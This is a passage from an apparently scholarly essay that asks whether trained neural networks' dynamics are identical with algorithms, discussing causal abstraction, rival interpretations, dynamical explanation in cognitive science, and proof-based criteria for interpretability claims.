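Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the same task, no grouping of individual neurons matched B₁ and B₂, but rotating a hidden layer revealed them. They therefore define implementation as a reversible translation of the network into new variables, followed by a grouping of these into the algorithm's variables. Whether a network implements an algorithm then depends on which translations we allow.

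### What unrestricted maps allow

Geiger and colleagues use another small circuit to show how much the choice of translations matters. D₁ records whether the first pair matches. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂, so nothing depends on D₁. But if we set B₁ equal to D₁, and set B₂ to 1 whenever D₁ and D₂ agree, the translated circuit matches the pairwise algorithm exactly.

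Interventions also match if we allow complicated ones. To "set B₁ to 0", an experimenter has to fix D₁ and rewire D₂ so that it ignores the first pair and outputs 1 when the second pair doesn't match. It seems strange to attribute the resulting behaviour to an algorithm that the circuit was already running, because the experimenter has replaced the mechanism that produced the answer.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a much more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complex the map can be. Geiger and colleagues roughly summarize these assumptions as requiring that the network produce the right outputs for the task, be large enough to accommodate the algorithm, and lose almost no information from one layer to the next.

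The last assumption suggests why such maps exist. If a hidden state preserves the whole input, a powerful map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. This is harder when the network discards information. In van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks, many streams lead to nearly the same hidden state. A map could recover the total number of ones only from tiny differences between these states, if any remain, and a little noise would erase them.

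Most interpretability researchers use linear maps, which prevents the map from performing so much of the computation itself. Sutter and colleagues argue that without this restriction, we have no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. They conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without assumptions about how networks encode information. According to Geiger and colleagues, the experiments also showed that some of the maps are very hard to find in practice. This does little to support the identity claim, because a map that nobody can find is still an alternative to the one that researchers have found.

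Geiger and colleagues accept the result and keep their liberal definition. An experimenter can use even a contrived map to control the network in the algorithm's terms, and they think this is enough for implementation, though not always for a good explanation. Their position is consistent, but it means that implementation in the liberal sense can't support the claim that the algorithm is identical with the dynamics. If a network implements every algorithm, the fact that it implements parity is no reason to identify its dynamics with parity rather than with any other algorithm.

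### Counting rival explanations

Rival explanations also arise without exotic maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of logic gates compute XOR, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

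They first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly after everything else is removed. They found 85, and could interpret each one as a combination of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. Then they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons whose states matched those of the algorithm under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

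One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count activations above 0.2 as "true", and AND if we count only those above 0.7.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and groups of neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

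Not all of these counts represent genuine disagreements. A circuit that can do the task once everything else is removed may not be the part that does it in the intact network. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but if one layer passes a value to the next, the value is in both places. The two perfectly matching algorithms are harder to dismiss, because interchange interventions should have distinguished them.

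XOR is also an unusually difficult case for uniqueness. The network gives one output after one pass, so its outputs provide no direct evidence about the intermediate steps. A streaming automaton gives an output after every possible continuation, which constrains the map much more. If a map satisfies the commuting condition and matches the outputs of a minimal automaton, the outputs that can follow a hidden state determine which automaton state it maps to, because the states of a minimal automaton differ in their future outputs. The second premise therefore holds for the two-state parity machine, although it can fail for algorithms whose steps cannot be inferred from the outputs.

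### Restricting the map or testing new inputs

The most common reply to the triviality results is to limit the map's complexity, as Cotler and Rezchikov do with their simple encoders and decoders. One reason to allow only linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily use linearly encoded information. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model.

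Requiring a linear map between network and algorithm would exclude an algorithm that some small recurrent networks do run. Geiger and colleagues cite networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its order of magnitude encodes the position. A linear map cannot separate the two. Requiring linearity does not guarantee a unique algorithm either. In Grant and colleagues' counting networks, unrestricted linear maps sometimes fitted two programs almost equally well. Preferring the simplest algorithm does not help much. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

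Another reply is to fix the map on some inputs and test it on new ones. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can judge pairs of shapes and faces. If the child uses the pairwise algorithm and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the same algorithm should work for pairs of arrows. A map fitted to shapes and faces after the fact gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues also cite evidence that locating an algorithm's variables in language models with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on unfamiliar versions of a task.

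Generalisation is probably the better test, because it allows complicated representations and still penalises maps that fit by accident. It also separated the countdown networks from the others, which normal intervals could not do. But it can't distinguish two algorithms that agree on every input. To tell those apart, researchers still need interventions and some limit on the map.

Méloux and colleagues also consider dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If an explanation only has to let us predict and control a network, several can be acceptable. This is a reasonable attitude towards explanation, but the usefulness of two rival algorithms does not show that the network's dynamics are identical with either of them.

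### Networks without a short algorithm

The remaining premise is that the network runs an algorithm simpler than itself. Méloux and colleagues describe this as a key assumption of mechanistic interpretability. They cite studies in which only a fraction of a network's neurons and connections were critical to its performance. These studies support the premise only weakly, because a smaller network may be no easier to describe as a set of steps.

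A counting argument shows that few functions have a description much shorter than their table of outputs. A function from ten binary inputs to one binary output has a table of 1,024 one-bit entries, so there are 2^1024 such functions. Fewer than 2^1000 descriptions are shorter than 1,000 bits, so at most one function in about 17 million has a description at least 25 bits shorter than its table.

If a network has 10,000 weights of 16 bits each, listing them takes 160,000 bits, and most settings of the weights have no appreciably shorter description. Different settings can compute the same function. For example, reordering 100 hidden units leaves the function unchanged, but ignoring their order saves only about 525 bits. A network with generic weights, which nobody has selected for any purpose, may therefore have no algorithm much shorter than the list of its weights. This is uncertain, because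 different weights may give the same function in many other ways.

Trained weights are not generic, and Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that training favours solutions with short descriptions. But training doesn't always find them. Some of van Rossem and Saxe's networks fitted all their training streams but performed at chance on long ones. The best algorithmic description of such a network may be little more than a table of its training streams. So the premise needs evidence for each network beyond a good training score.

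One can always make the premise true by treating the network as its own algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call this the trivial interpretation. The identity claim is then true, but it means only that the dynamics are identical with themselves.

### Equivalence without a stated algorithm

Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without requiring anyone to write that interpretation down. They use "interpretation" to mean an algorithm at a chosen level of abstraction. They hold that two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, meaning that each describes every model the other does.

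Their test needs a variant of each network that should have the same interpretation, which they make by altering components that don't affect the network's behaviour on the task. They then check whether the first network's activity is more like its own variant's or the second network's, measuring similarity by how well a linear map converts one set of activations into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer only about half the time, and the score is near 1. If each network's own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

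They tried this on transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They built six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks with the same solution scored high. Pairs with different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting solution averaged 0.01.

They also tested two families of language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that the GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and the Pythia models another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. The test relies on the earlier research, because the variants were made by altering components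 outside the circuits those researchers had found.

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect activity with interpretation. In simplified form, the upper bound is

d(A₁, A₂) ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + r + e

Here d measures the distance between the implementations of the interpretations A₁ and A₂, and r is the difference between the two networks' activity. e accounts for various errors, including any difference between the networks' outputs. Each κ is the distance between the two most dissimilar implementations of one interpretation. Similar activity is therefore strong evidence for a shared algorithm only when each interpretation is detailed enough that its implementations are all similar. An interpretation that specifies only the input–output function covers every network that computes that function, so κ is large and the bound is weak.

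Equivalence in this sense gives the right result for Seiller's example, since the two versions of Euclid's algorithm are not equivalent when the less specific one has more implementations. The two-state and four-state parity machines are also not equivalent, because the unit with a = 2 implements only the two-state machine. Using linear maps to compare activity is more questionable. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that recurrent networks with nearly the same fixed-point graph could look very different on a linear measure, so a low similarity score may reflect different activation functions rather than different algorithms.

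Two networks can thus share an algorithm without sharing their dynamics, but within one network, the algorithm's states can still be identical with regions of the network's state space. Given a level of abstraction, a domain of inputs and a limit on the map between the two descriptions, the parity network is in the state *odd* just when its hidden state lies in a particular region, and these are the same fact. A step of the automaton is likewise the update that carries the hidden state from one region to another. Where the reduction is approximate, only a corrected version of the algorithm is identical with the dynamics. In the sentiment network, for example, the position along the slow curve is a leaky total of the words so far, and nothing in the network is the exact total.

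## Whether the dynamics explain without an algorithm

Once researchers know how a sentiment network's state moves, what do they gain by also calling the movement a leaky total? Some philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that a system's dynamics can explain its behaviour without an algorithm. Others accept algorithmic descriptions, but only as approximations. Both groups were arguing mostly about minds and brains, although several of their test cases are small neural networks.

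### The steam-engine governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder made the best-known case for explaining cognition without algorithms. His example was James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed when the load or the steam pressure changes. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the throttle valve, so less steam gets through and the engine slows down.

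Van Gelder contrasted this dynamical solution with a computational one, as the blog post *What else could it be?* (2010) explains. A computational governor would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the target, calculate how far to move the valve, move it, and start again. In Watt's governor, the angle θ between the arms and the vertical simply obeys

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

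Here ω is the engine's speed, n the gearing, l the length of the arms, g the strength of gravity and r the friction. The first term represents the outward effect of rotation on the arms, the second the downward pull of gravity and the third the slowing effect of friction. At a constant engine speed, the arms settle where cos θ = g/(l n²ω²). If they are half a metre long and n is 1, they settle at about 38 degrees for a speed of 5 radians per second and at about 66 degrees for 7. In a working engine, the angle also affects the speed through the valve, so the two change together.

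Van Gelder's argument has roughly these steps:

1. Nothing in the governor represents the engine's speed.
2. Its movement does not divide into separate operations.
3. An algorithm performs separate operations on representations, so the governor does not run one. Its equations explain it anyway.
4. Thinking might work in the same way.

Van Gelder supported the first step by testing whether calling some part a representation helps to explain how the system works. The arm angle, which seems to represent the speed, matches it only after the arms have settled. While the speed is changing, the arms lag behind it and also help to change it. He concluded that "standing for" is too simple a relation to describe this interaction.

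William Bechtel replied in 1998, as Tonneau reports, that the arm angle does represent the speed. This seems right, because the valve responds to the speed only through the angle. The angle lags behind the speed, but a thermometer also lags behind the temperature it indicates. An algorithm requires more than a representation, however. The second step is harder to dispute, because any division of the governor's smooth movement into operations would be arbitrary.

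The argument is weakest in moving from the governor to thinking. With a fixed load and steam pressure, a well-adjusted governor always brings the engine back to the same speed. It has one attractor, so, like the parity unit with a = 0.9, it cannot store even two items. A network with several attractors may have natural divisions in its state space that the governor lacks.

A continuous system can also compute. Isaac argues in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation* that the case against computation relies too much on intuitions about simple systems like the governor. He prefers a comparison with analog computers such as the MONIAC, which modelled a national economy with flowing water. The level in a tank is the running total of inflow minus outflow, so the tank adds and subtracts without discrete steps.

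Van Gelder accepts that dynamical systems can compute, but he opposes the idea that minds are digital computers. His criterion is whether distances between a system's states affect its behaviour. In a typical Turing machine they do not, because only which symbol is on the tape matters. He also accepts that a laptop is a dynamical system at the level of its circuits, so his claim concerns the highest level relevant to explaining what a system does.

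Under this criterion, the parity unit with a = 2 counts as digital once it has settled, because only the sign of its state affects its answers. A sentiment network counts as dynamical, because its answer depends on how far the state has moved along the slow curve. But the leaky sum that describes this movement is also an algorithm, so the criterion doesn't determine whether there is an algorithm, only whether it operates on discrete states or continuous quantities.

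Wheeler, in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, also holds that cognition is non-computational, but finds the most compelling reasons in research on agents that act in an environment rather than in the governor. Mitchell, in *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, answers van Gelder that a full account needs both computational and dynamical concepts, and that the important problem is how information-processing structures emerge in dynamical systems. Randall Beer, in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, argues that the idea of a dynamical system is by itself too weak to be a theory of anything.

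### Smolensky's approximate symbols

In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky took an intermediate position. Connectionism is the project of explaining the mind with neural networks. Smolensky held that an exact account of intuitive thinking has to describe the activity of a network's units, and that descriptions in terms of symbols and rules approximate this account, as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

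One of his reasons was that networks satisfy soft constraints. A positive connection between two units favours both being active, but other connections can outweigh it. His example was a network that answered questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the current when a resistance increases. Given a well-posed question and enough time, it answered as if it were applying Ohm's law. Given an inconsistent question or too little time, it still produced an answer that satisfied many of the constraints. A program that applied the law rigidly might have produced no answer in those cases.

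Smolensky's other main reason was that the patterns that act as symbols in a network vary with context. If we subtract the pattern of activity for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee, the remaining pattern represents coffee as a hot brown liquid touching porcelain. If we subtract the pattern for an empty can from the pattern for a can of coffee, the remaining pattern represents something more like dry granules. The two remaining patterns are similar enough for us to call both "coffee", but a rule that treats them as the same symbol ignores differences that can affect what the network does next.

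This is a loose reduction, in the terms used for theories. Ohm's law is the original theory R, and the soft constraints imply a corrected version that holds for well-posed questions. Unusually, Ohm's law becomes more accurate the longer Smolensky's circuit network runs, whereas the unit that remembers *up* or *down* follows its rule for only eleven steps under a weak steady input.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

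Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued the opposite in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, also from 1988. They pointed out that people who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A symbolic system explains this easily, since it builds both sentences from the same parts by the same rules, but a network could be wired to represent only one of them. They concluded that networks either lack structured symbols and leave this pattern unexplained, or have them and merely implement a symbolic system. In the second case, the details of the network's units matter no more to psychology than the details of transistors do to a programmer.

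Implementation in this sense requires the symbolic rules to reduce smoothly to the network's dynamics, but the bridging map can differ between networks. Fodor could therefore accept a smooth reduction within one network and still deny that psychology as a whole reduces to anything about networks.

Smolensky's answer was that a network can have structure without containing separate symbols. He represented a sentence by multiplying a list of numbers for each name by a list for its role, and adding the results. Let John be (1, 1) and Mary (1, −1), and let the lover's role be (1, 1) and the loved one's (1, −1). Multiplying every number in a name by every number in its role gives four activations:

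- "John loves Mary" is (1, 1, 1, 1) + (1, −1, −1, 1) = (2, 0, 0, 2).
- "Mary loves John" is (1, 1, −1, −1) + (1, −1, 1, −1) = (2, 0, 0, −2).

No unit or group of units stands for John alone, but a simple linear calculation recovers who loves whom. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that parts which can only be recovered by calculation are not really present, so they cannot cause anything.

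Interventions can test this. To replace John with Mary as the lover in the first sentence, an experimenter adds (0, 0, −2, −2) to its pattern, which gives (2, 0, −2, 0), the pattern for "Mary loves Mary". If the network then answers questions about the new sentence correctly, and similar changes work for other names and roles, the lover's role causally affects the network's answers even though it is spread over all four units. This would support Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that the network implements a symbolic system, though not their assumption that the symbols must be separate items. If the changes work only for some names or in some contexts, Smolensky's looser relation is the better description.

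### Laws or mechanisms

If a dynamical account can stand by itself, it remains unclear what kind of explanation it gives. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, criticises the usual answer, which is that it deduces behaviour from a law. The standard example is a model by Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz of people wagging their two index fingers. At low speeds, people can keep up either a mirror-image pattern or a parallel one, like windscreen wipers. At high speeds, only the mirror-image pattern is stable. The model describes the difference in phase φ between the fingers by

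dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where b/a falls as the fingers speed up. The parallel pattern is φ = 180 degrees. Near it, a small displacement grows at the rate a − 4b, so the pattern is stable only while b/a is above 0.25. The model also predicts that people who have switched to the mirror-image pattern will not switch back when they slow down.

This is a successful derivation, but some critics say it describes the behaviour without explaining it. The equation contains only quantities an observer can see from outside, and doesn't show why fingers obey it. A mechanistic explanation would show why by identifying the system's parts and how their organised activity produces the behaviour.

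Zednik argues that some dynamical explanations are mechanistic, and his main case is an artificial neural network from Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*. Beer's simulated agent has 14 neurons and moves sideways beneath a falling object. He trained the network with a genetic algorithm rather than gradient descent, repeatedly selecting and varying the best performers until the agent caught circles and avoided diamonds. The agent scans the object from side to side before catching or avoiding it.

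To explain the scanning, Beer divided the model's 16 equations into 14 for the agent's network and two for the positions of agent and object. For each position of the object relative to the agent, he worked out how the agent would eventually move if its sensory input stayed fixed. This gave a map of regions that drive the agent towards the object or away from it. The agent turns round if it stays long enough in a region that drives it the other way, and overshoots if it crosses the region quickly. The scanning consists of these turns and overshoots. Changing the size of the regions changes how often the agent catches things, as the account predicts.

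Zednik counts the network and the environment as parts of a mechanism, although each continuously affects the other. He notes that Beer explained the network's own contribution by adding up the maps of four neurons, which roughly reproduced the map of the whole network. This is a good example of explaining a network's behaviour without an algorithm, though it does not show that no algorithm could be found.

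Mazviita Chirimuuta doubts that all good explanations in neuroscience are constitutive, meaning that they explain what a whole does by what its parts do. Her example in a 2014 paper is normalisation, a computation that divides a neuron's response by the pooled activity of its neighbours. Different brain areas perform it with different biological mechanisms. Neuroscientists explain why it is so common by showing that it encodes information efficiently, and listing the parts of one circuit would not answer that question. Similarly, an account of how a neural population's activity moves through state space need not be constitutive. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, think that Beer's agents can also explain without being constitutive, as deliberately simple models that share only the relevant features with real organisms.

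David Barack's *Mental Machines* (2019) keeps the idea of parts but defines them by their dynamics. On his account, neuroscientists divide a mental capacity into functions, describe each function mathematically, and match it to a mathematical description of some neural dynamics. For example, they might match the accumulation of evidence to a threshold with neural activity that climbs to a fixed level. This matching is very close to looking for a bridging map, so Barack's explanations may still need a reduction, at least of each function separately.

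Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as a part. In an artificial network, an experimenter can change the state along one direction in state space without changing it along the others. That is most of what we require of a part when we test a mechanism, even though no one could physically remove a direction from a brain.

### Explaining a mistake without deriving a theory

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook recommend mechanistic explanation for AI systems. They propose studying complex networks as biologists study organisms, by dividing a behaviour into simpler functions, finding the parts that seem to perform them, and altering those parts to check that they do. The parts need not be single neurons or layers.

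One of their examples is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Knowing that the label was responsible did not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to written words for it. With this knowledge, they could explain the mistake and predict others like it.

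Explaining this did not require deriving one theory from another. A derivation shows that certain laws hold wherever its assumptions hold, and it need not mention any parts. Casey's theorem, for instance, implies separate regions for *even* and *odd* without identifying the units that produce them. The finding about CLIP does identify units, but CLIP's response to every possible label cannot be derived from it. Zednik calls mechanistic explanation "reductive" because it explains a system's behaviour by its parts, which is a weaker requirement than deriving the laws of one description from another.

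A mechanistic explanation can still involve an algorithm if the operations it assigns to the parts are the algorithm's steps. Zednik gives the example of a recurrent network that Jeffrey Elman trained in 1991 to predict the next word of a sentence. Elman analysed the main directions of variation in the hidden units and identified three operations, which track whether a noun is singular or plural, whether it is subject or object, and whether the verb takes an object. Each operation was spread over the whole hidden layer. Saying that the network performs these operations still requires a bridging map from patterns of activation to categories such as "singular" and "plural".

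### Two analyses of one agent

Small evolved agents allow a direct comparison because researchers can analyse the same network in more than one way. Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007) evolved agents that had to learn which of two smells signalled edible food, and relearn it whenever the relation was reversed. The researchers recorded the state of the simplest successful network, which had three neurons, after each smell and each reward or punishment. They found that the recorded states formed clusters, and drew a finite automaton with one state for each cluster.

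Phattanasri and colleagues wrote that the automaton merely summarises the normal operation of the network, but also that the network implements the automaton. These statements are compatible if the reduction holds only for a limited set of inputs. To find the attractors, they also studied what happens when a smell never goes away. The dynamics determine what the network does in this case, but it can't be inferred from an automaton derived from normal trials.

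In 2015 Beer and Paul Williams compared the dynamics of an agent with its information flow. The agent watches one object fall, then has to catch a second one if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise.

For the dynamical analysis, they held the sensory input fixed at each moment and looked for the attractors the network would have under that input. Early in the second object's fall, there was a single attractor, and the network's state moved towards it on every trial. Later there were two, and the trajectories that ended in a catch separated from those that ended in avoidance. This explains how small differences left by the first object can grow into opposite decisions, and why the decision comes when it does.

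The other analysis measured mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Beer and Williams tracked how much information each neuron's state carried about the first object's size, and where this information remained after the object had gone. They also found a neuron that carried information about the relative size of the two objects. It carried the most information when the trajectories for catching and avoiding were furthest apart.

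Beer, in *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, describes the two theories as distinct mathematical lenses and suggests asking what each reveals and how the results relate. A simple example shows the limits of deriving one from the other. Suppose the first object has one of four equally likely sizes, which leave a neuron at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The neuron then carries 2 bits of information about the size. If the experimenter uses only two of the sizes, it carries 1 bit, although the network is the same. If the four sizes left the neuron at 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 instead, it would still carry 2 bits, but the network would have to compare the sizes differently.

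So the information can be calculated from the dynamics if we also know how often each size occurs. It cannot be calculated from a single trajectory, because it depends on how the trajectories differ across trials. The dynamics do not follow from the amounts of information, which are the same for many different networks. There may still be regularities that link the two. *Guided Self-Organization of Input-Driven Recurrent Neural Networks* (Obst and Boedecker, 2013) reports that in recurrent networks performing a memorisation task, the storage and transfer of information both peaked near the point where the dynamics become unstable. This was an experimental finding about one task and does not follow from either theory.

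Both analyses fit the algorithm "store the first size, compare it with the second, then move", but neither establishes that the network uses it. The neurons could carry information that the rest of the network ignores, like the spare parity unit, and another way of deciding could also produce two attractors. Intervening on the stored size would be a better test.

The stored value may be outside the network. *Information theoretic analysis of computational models* (2021) describes an earlier agent by Williams and colleagues that also judged whether objects were smaller or larger than those before them. The agent's position carried almost perfect information about the size of the object it had seen, so in effect it used its position as a memory. A bridging map defined only on the network's activations could miss this memory. If the agent runs an algorithm, that algorithm reduces to the dynamics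 of the network and its surroundings together. The same would be true of a language model that writes down an intermediate result and reads it later.

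## What an interpretability result must show to count as a reduction

When researchers report that a network runs a certain algorithm, their evidence may be a well-fitting formula, a successful intervention or a mathematical proof. These support claims of very different strength. In a reduction, the algorithm's rules, or a corrected version of them, follow from the network's dynamics and a bridging map. A result that establishes this should provide:

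1. an explicit bridging map of limited complexity;
2. a derivation from the weights, not only a fit to behaviour;
3. agreement between the network and the algorithm under intervention;
4. a stated domain, error and time horizon;
5. an account of where and why the algorithm fails;
6. uniqueness up to a stated equivalence.

Most of this list comes from existing work on reduction and interpretability. We added the account of failures and the uniqueness requirement, adapting ideas from Schaffner and from Sun and Toneva, who developed them for other purposes.

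### Reasons and tests

The limit on the map comes from Cotler and Rezchikov. Sutter and colleagues proved that without a limit, researchers could match almost any network to any algorithm. A good test is to fit the same kind of map to something that should not contain the algorithm's states, such as an untrained network or shuffled labels. If the fit is just as good, the match is little evidence about the trained network. The linear map from a transformer's activations to belief states passes this test, because the fractal collapsed when Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs. The network that only stores its input as a binary number fails, because its map has to count the ones itself.

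The demand for a derivation comes from Nagel's account. A fit to behaviour covers only the inputs someone has tried. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) similarly distinguishes between estimates deduced from a network's structure and estimates generalised from examples. The test is whether researchers can calculate the algorithm's rule and its error from the weights with less work than running the network on every input. Running the network on every input is also a derivation of a sort, but it doesn't use the algorithm.

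One result that nearly counts as a reduction concerns a 432-parameter network that ARC published as a challenge. A reader found that four of its hidden units closely follow a formula (R² = 0.992) based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest arrived. However, the reader fitted the formula to recorded activations and could only partly explain how the weights produce it.

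The intervention requirement comes from causal abstraction, and a drop in performance when researchers disable a component is not enough to meet it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts their singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. Language models can also compensate for missing components. Researchers should therefore state what operation a component performs and predict which later quantities will change, how they will change, and which will not. The LSTM that Grant and colleagues trained to count meets the requirement on most trials. A spare unit that records parity does not meet it, because the unit sends no signals.

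Rosaler's approximate condition supplies the domain, error and horizon. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reach a similar conclusion from Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. They add that one must say how to measure precision. If researchers state the limits of a claim, others can search for counterexamples within them.

Findings from a single input fail this test. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) partly addresses this for transformers with a method that bounds how an attention head behaves for every input in a neighbourhood of the one observed. A certificate might guarantee, for example, that the same few tokens receive the most attention throughout the neighbourhood. These certificates distinguish between published findings that look equally good on single inputs, but each covers only a small neighbourhood of one input, which is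 far less than a whole task.

Schaffner required a corrected theory to show why the original was wrong. This requirement also has a practical use for networks, because an algorithm that agrees with a network on 95% of inputs could fail at random or on every input of one important kind. To count as a reduction, an account should predict which inputs will produce failures before anyone runs the network on those inputs. The Pizza algorithm for modular addition does well by this standard, because it predicts trouble when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that trained networks compensate with secondary frequencies at twice the main ones, where such numbers no longer lie opposite each other.

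Finally, if two different algorithms pass every other test, we have no reason to identify the dynamics with either. Anyone claiming a reduction should therefore state which algorithms they treat as equivalent and rule out the others. The parity network passes if we treat automata with the same minimal form as equivalent, although this ignores the difference between the two-state and four-state machines. The XOR network of Méloux and colleagues fails because two distinct algorithms matched it perfectly under interchange interventions.

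Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object to the search for one true way of dividing a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any of these as the only correct level. They hold that a good decomposition supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that different purposes can favour different decompositions. This seems right as an objection to a single correct decomposition across all levels, but it has less force once a level is stated. Levels can also nest, as the two parity machines do. But Williams and colleagues also allow models that cut across one another, and such models would support claims of implementation but not of identity.

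### Turning an interpretation into a proof

Two lines of research require a literal derivation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses programs that compute a guaranteed lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights. The proof consists of a record of the program's run and a general argument that the method is valid, so faster programs give shorter proofs. An interpretation is useful if it shortens the proof without lowering the bound too much.

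Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. So if the input is 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 gets about 53% of the attention, slightly more than the three 39s together.

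The brute-force proof runs a network on all 64⁴, or about 17 million, inputs. A shorter proof uses the fact that a transformer of this kind is correct on an input if it is correct on certain simpler inputs, each with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Their sub-cubic proofs rely more on the interpretation, for example by approximating the large table that determines attention with one main direction, which measures the size of a number.

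| Type of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Basic sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof needs 16 times less computation again, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower. Some strategies that are more compact guarantee only about 30% accuracy. The networks are equally accurate in every case, but the guarantee falls because the proof has to use the worst case for anything the interpretation leaves out. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee was higher when the network's attention table was closer to having a single direction, so a more faithful interpretation gives a better bound.

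Worst-case error bounds become very loose when many small errors combine. Suppose a calculation adds 1,000 terms, each of which may be wrong by 0.01 in either direction. If the errors are independent, their sum will typically be about 0.3, but a proof that doesn't use their independence has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they approximated each of the matrices behind the attention table separately. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

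A bound on accuracy only indirectly supports the claim that the network runs an algorithm. It does so because a short proof with a good bound exists only if the weights have the structure that the proof uses.

### Using proofs to judge explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to settle part of a dispute. Two earlier teams had proposed different algorithms for networks that learn to combine the elements of a group. In the main example, the network receives two ways of reordering five objects and must output the effect of doing one after the other. There are 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

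Wu and colleagues found structure in the weights that both teams had missed. To test their own explanation, they constructed an idealised network that follows it exactly. They then calculated how far the correct answer's score leads the others in this network, and bounded how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the correct answer leads by 5 points and no score can be off by more than 2, it must also win in the real network. If scores can be off by 3, the bound no longer guarantees that it wins. An incorrect explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

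The resulting check ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not obtain any useful bound using only the earlier explanations. This is good evidence that their explanation is more complete. It doesn't show that the earlier ones were entirely wrong, and Wu and colleagues present their own as a step towards unifying them. The networks without a strong guarantee are harder to interpret, because they may run a different algorithm or the proof may give too loose a bound.

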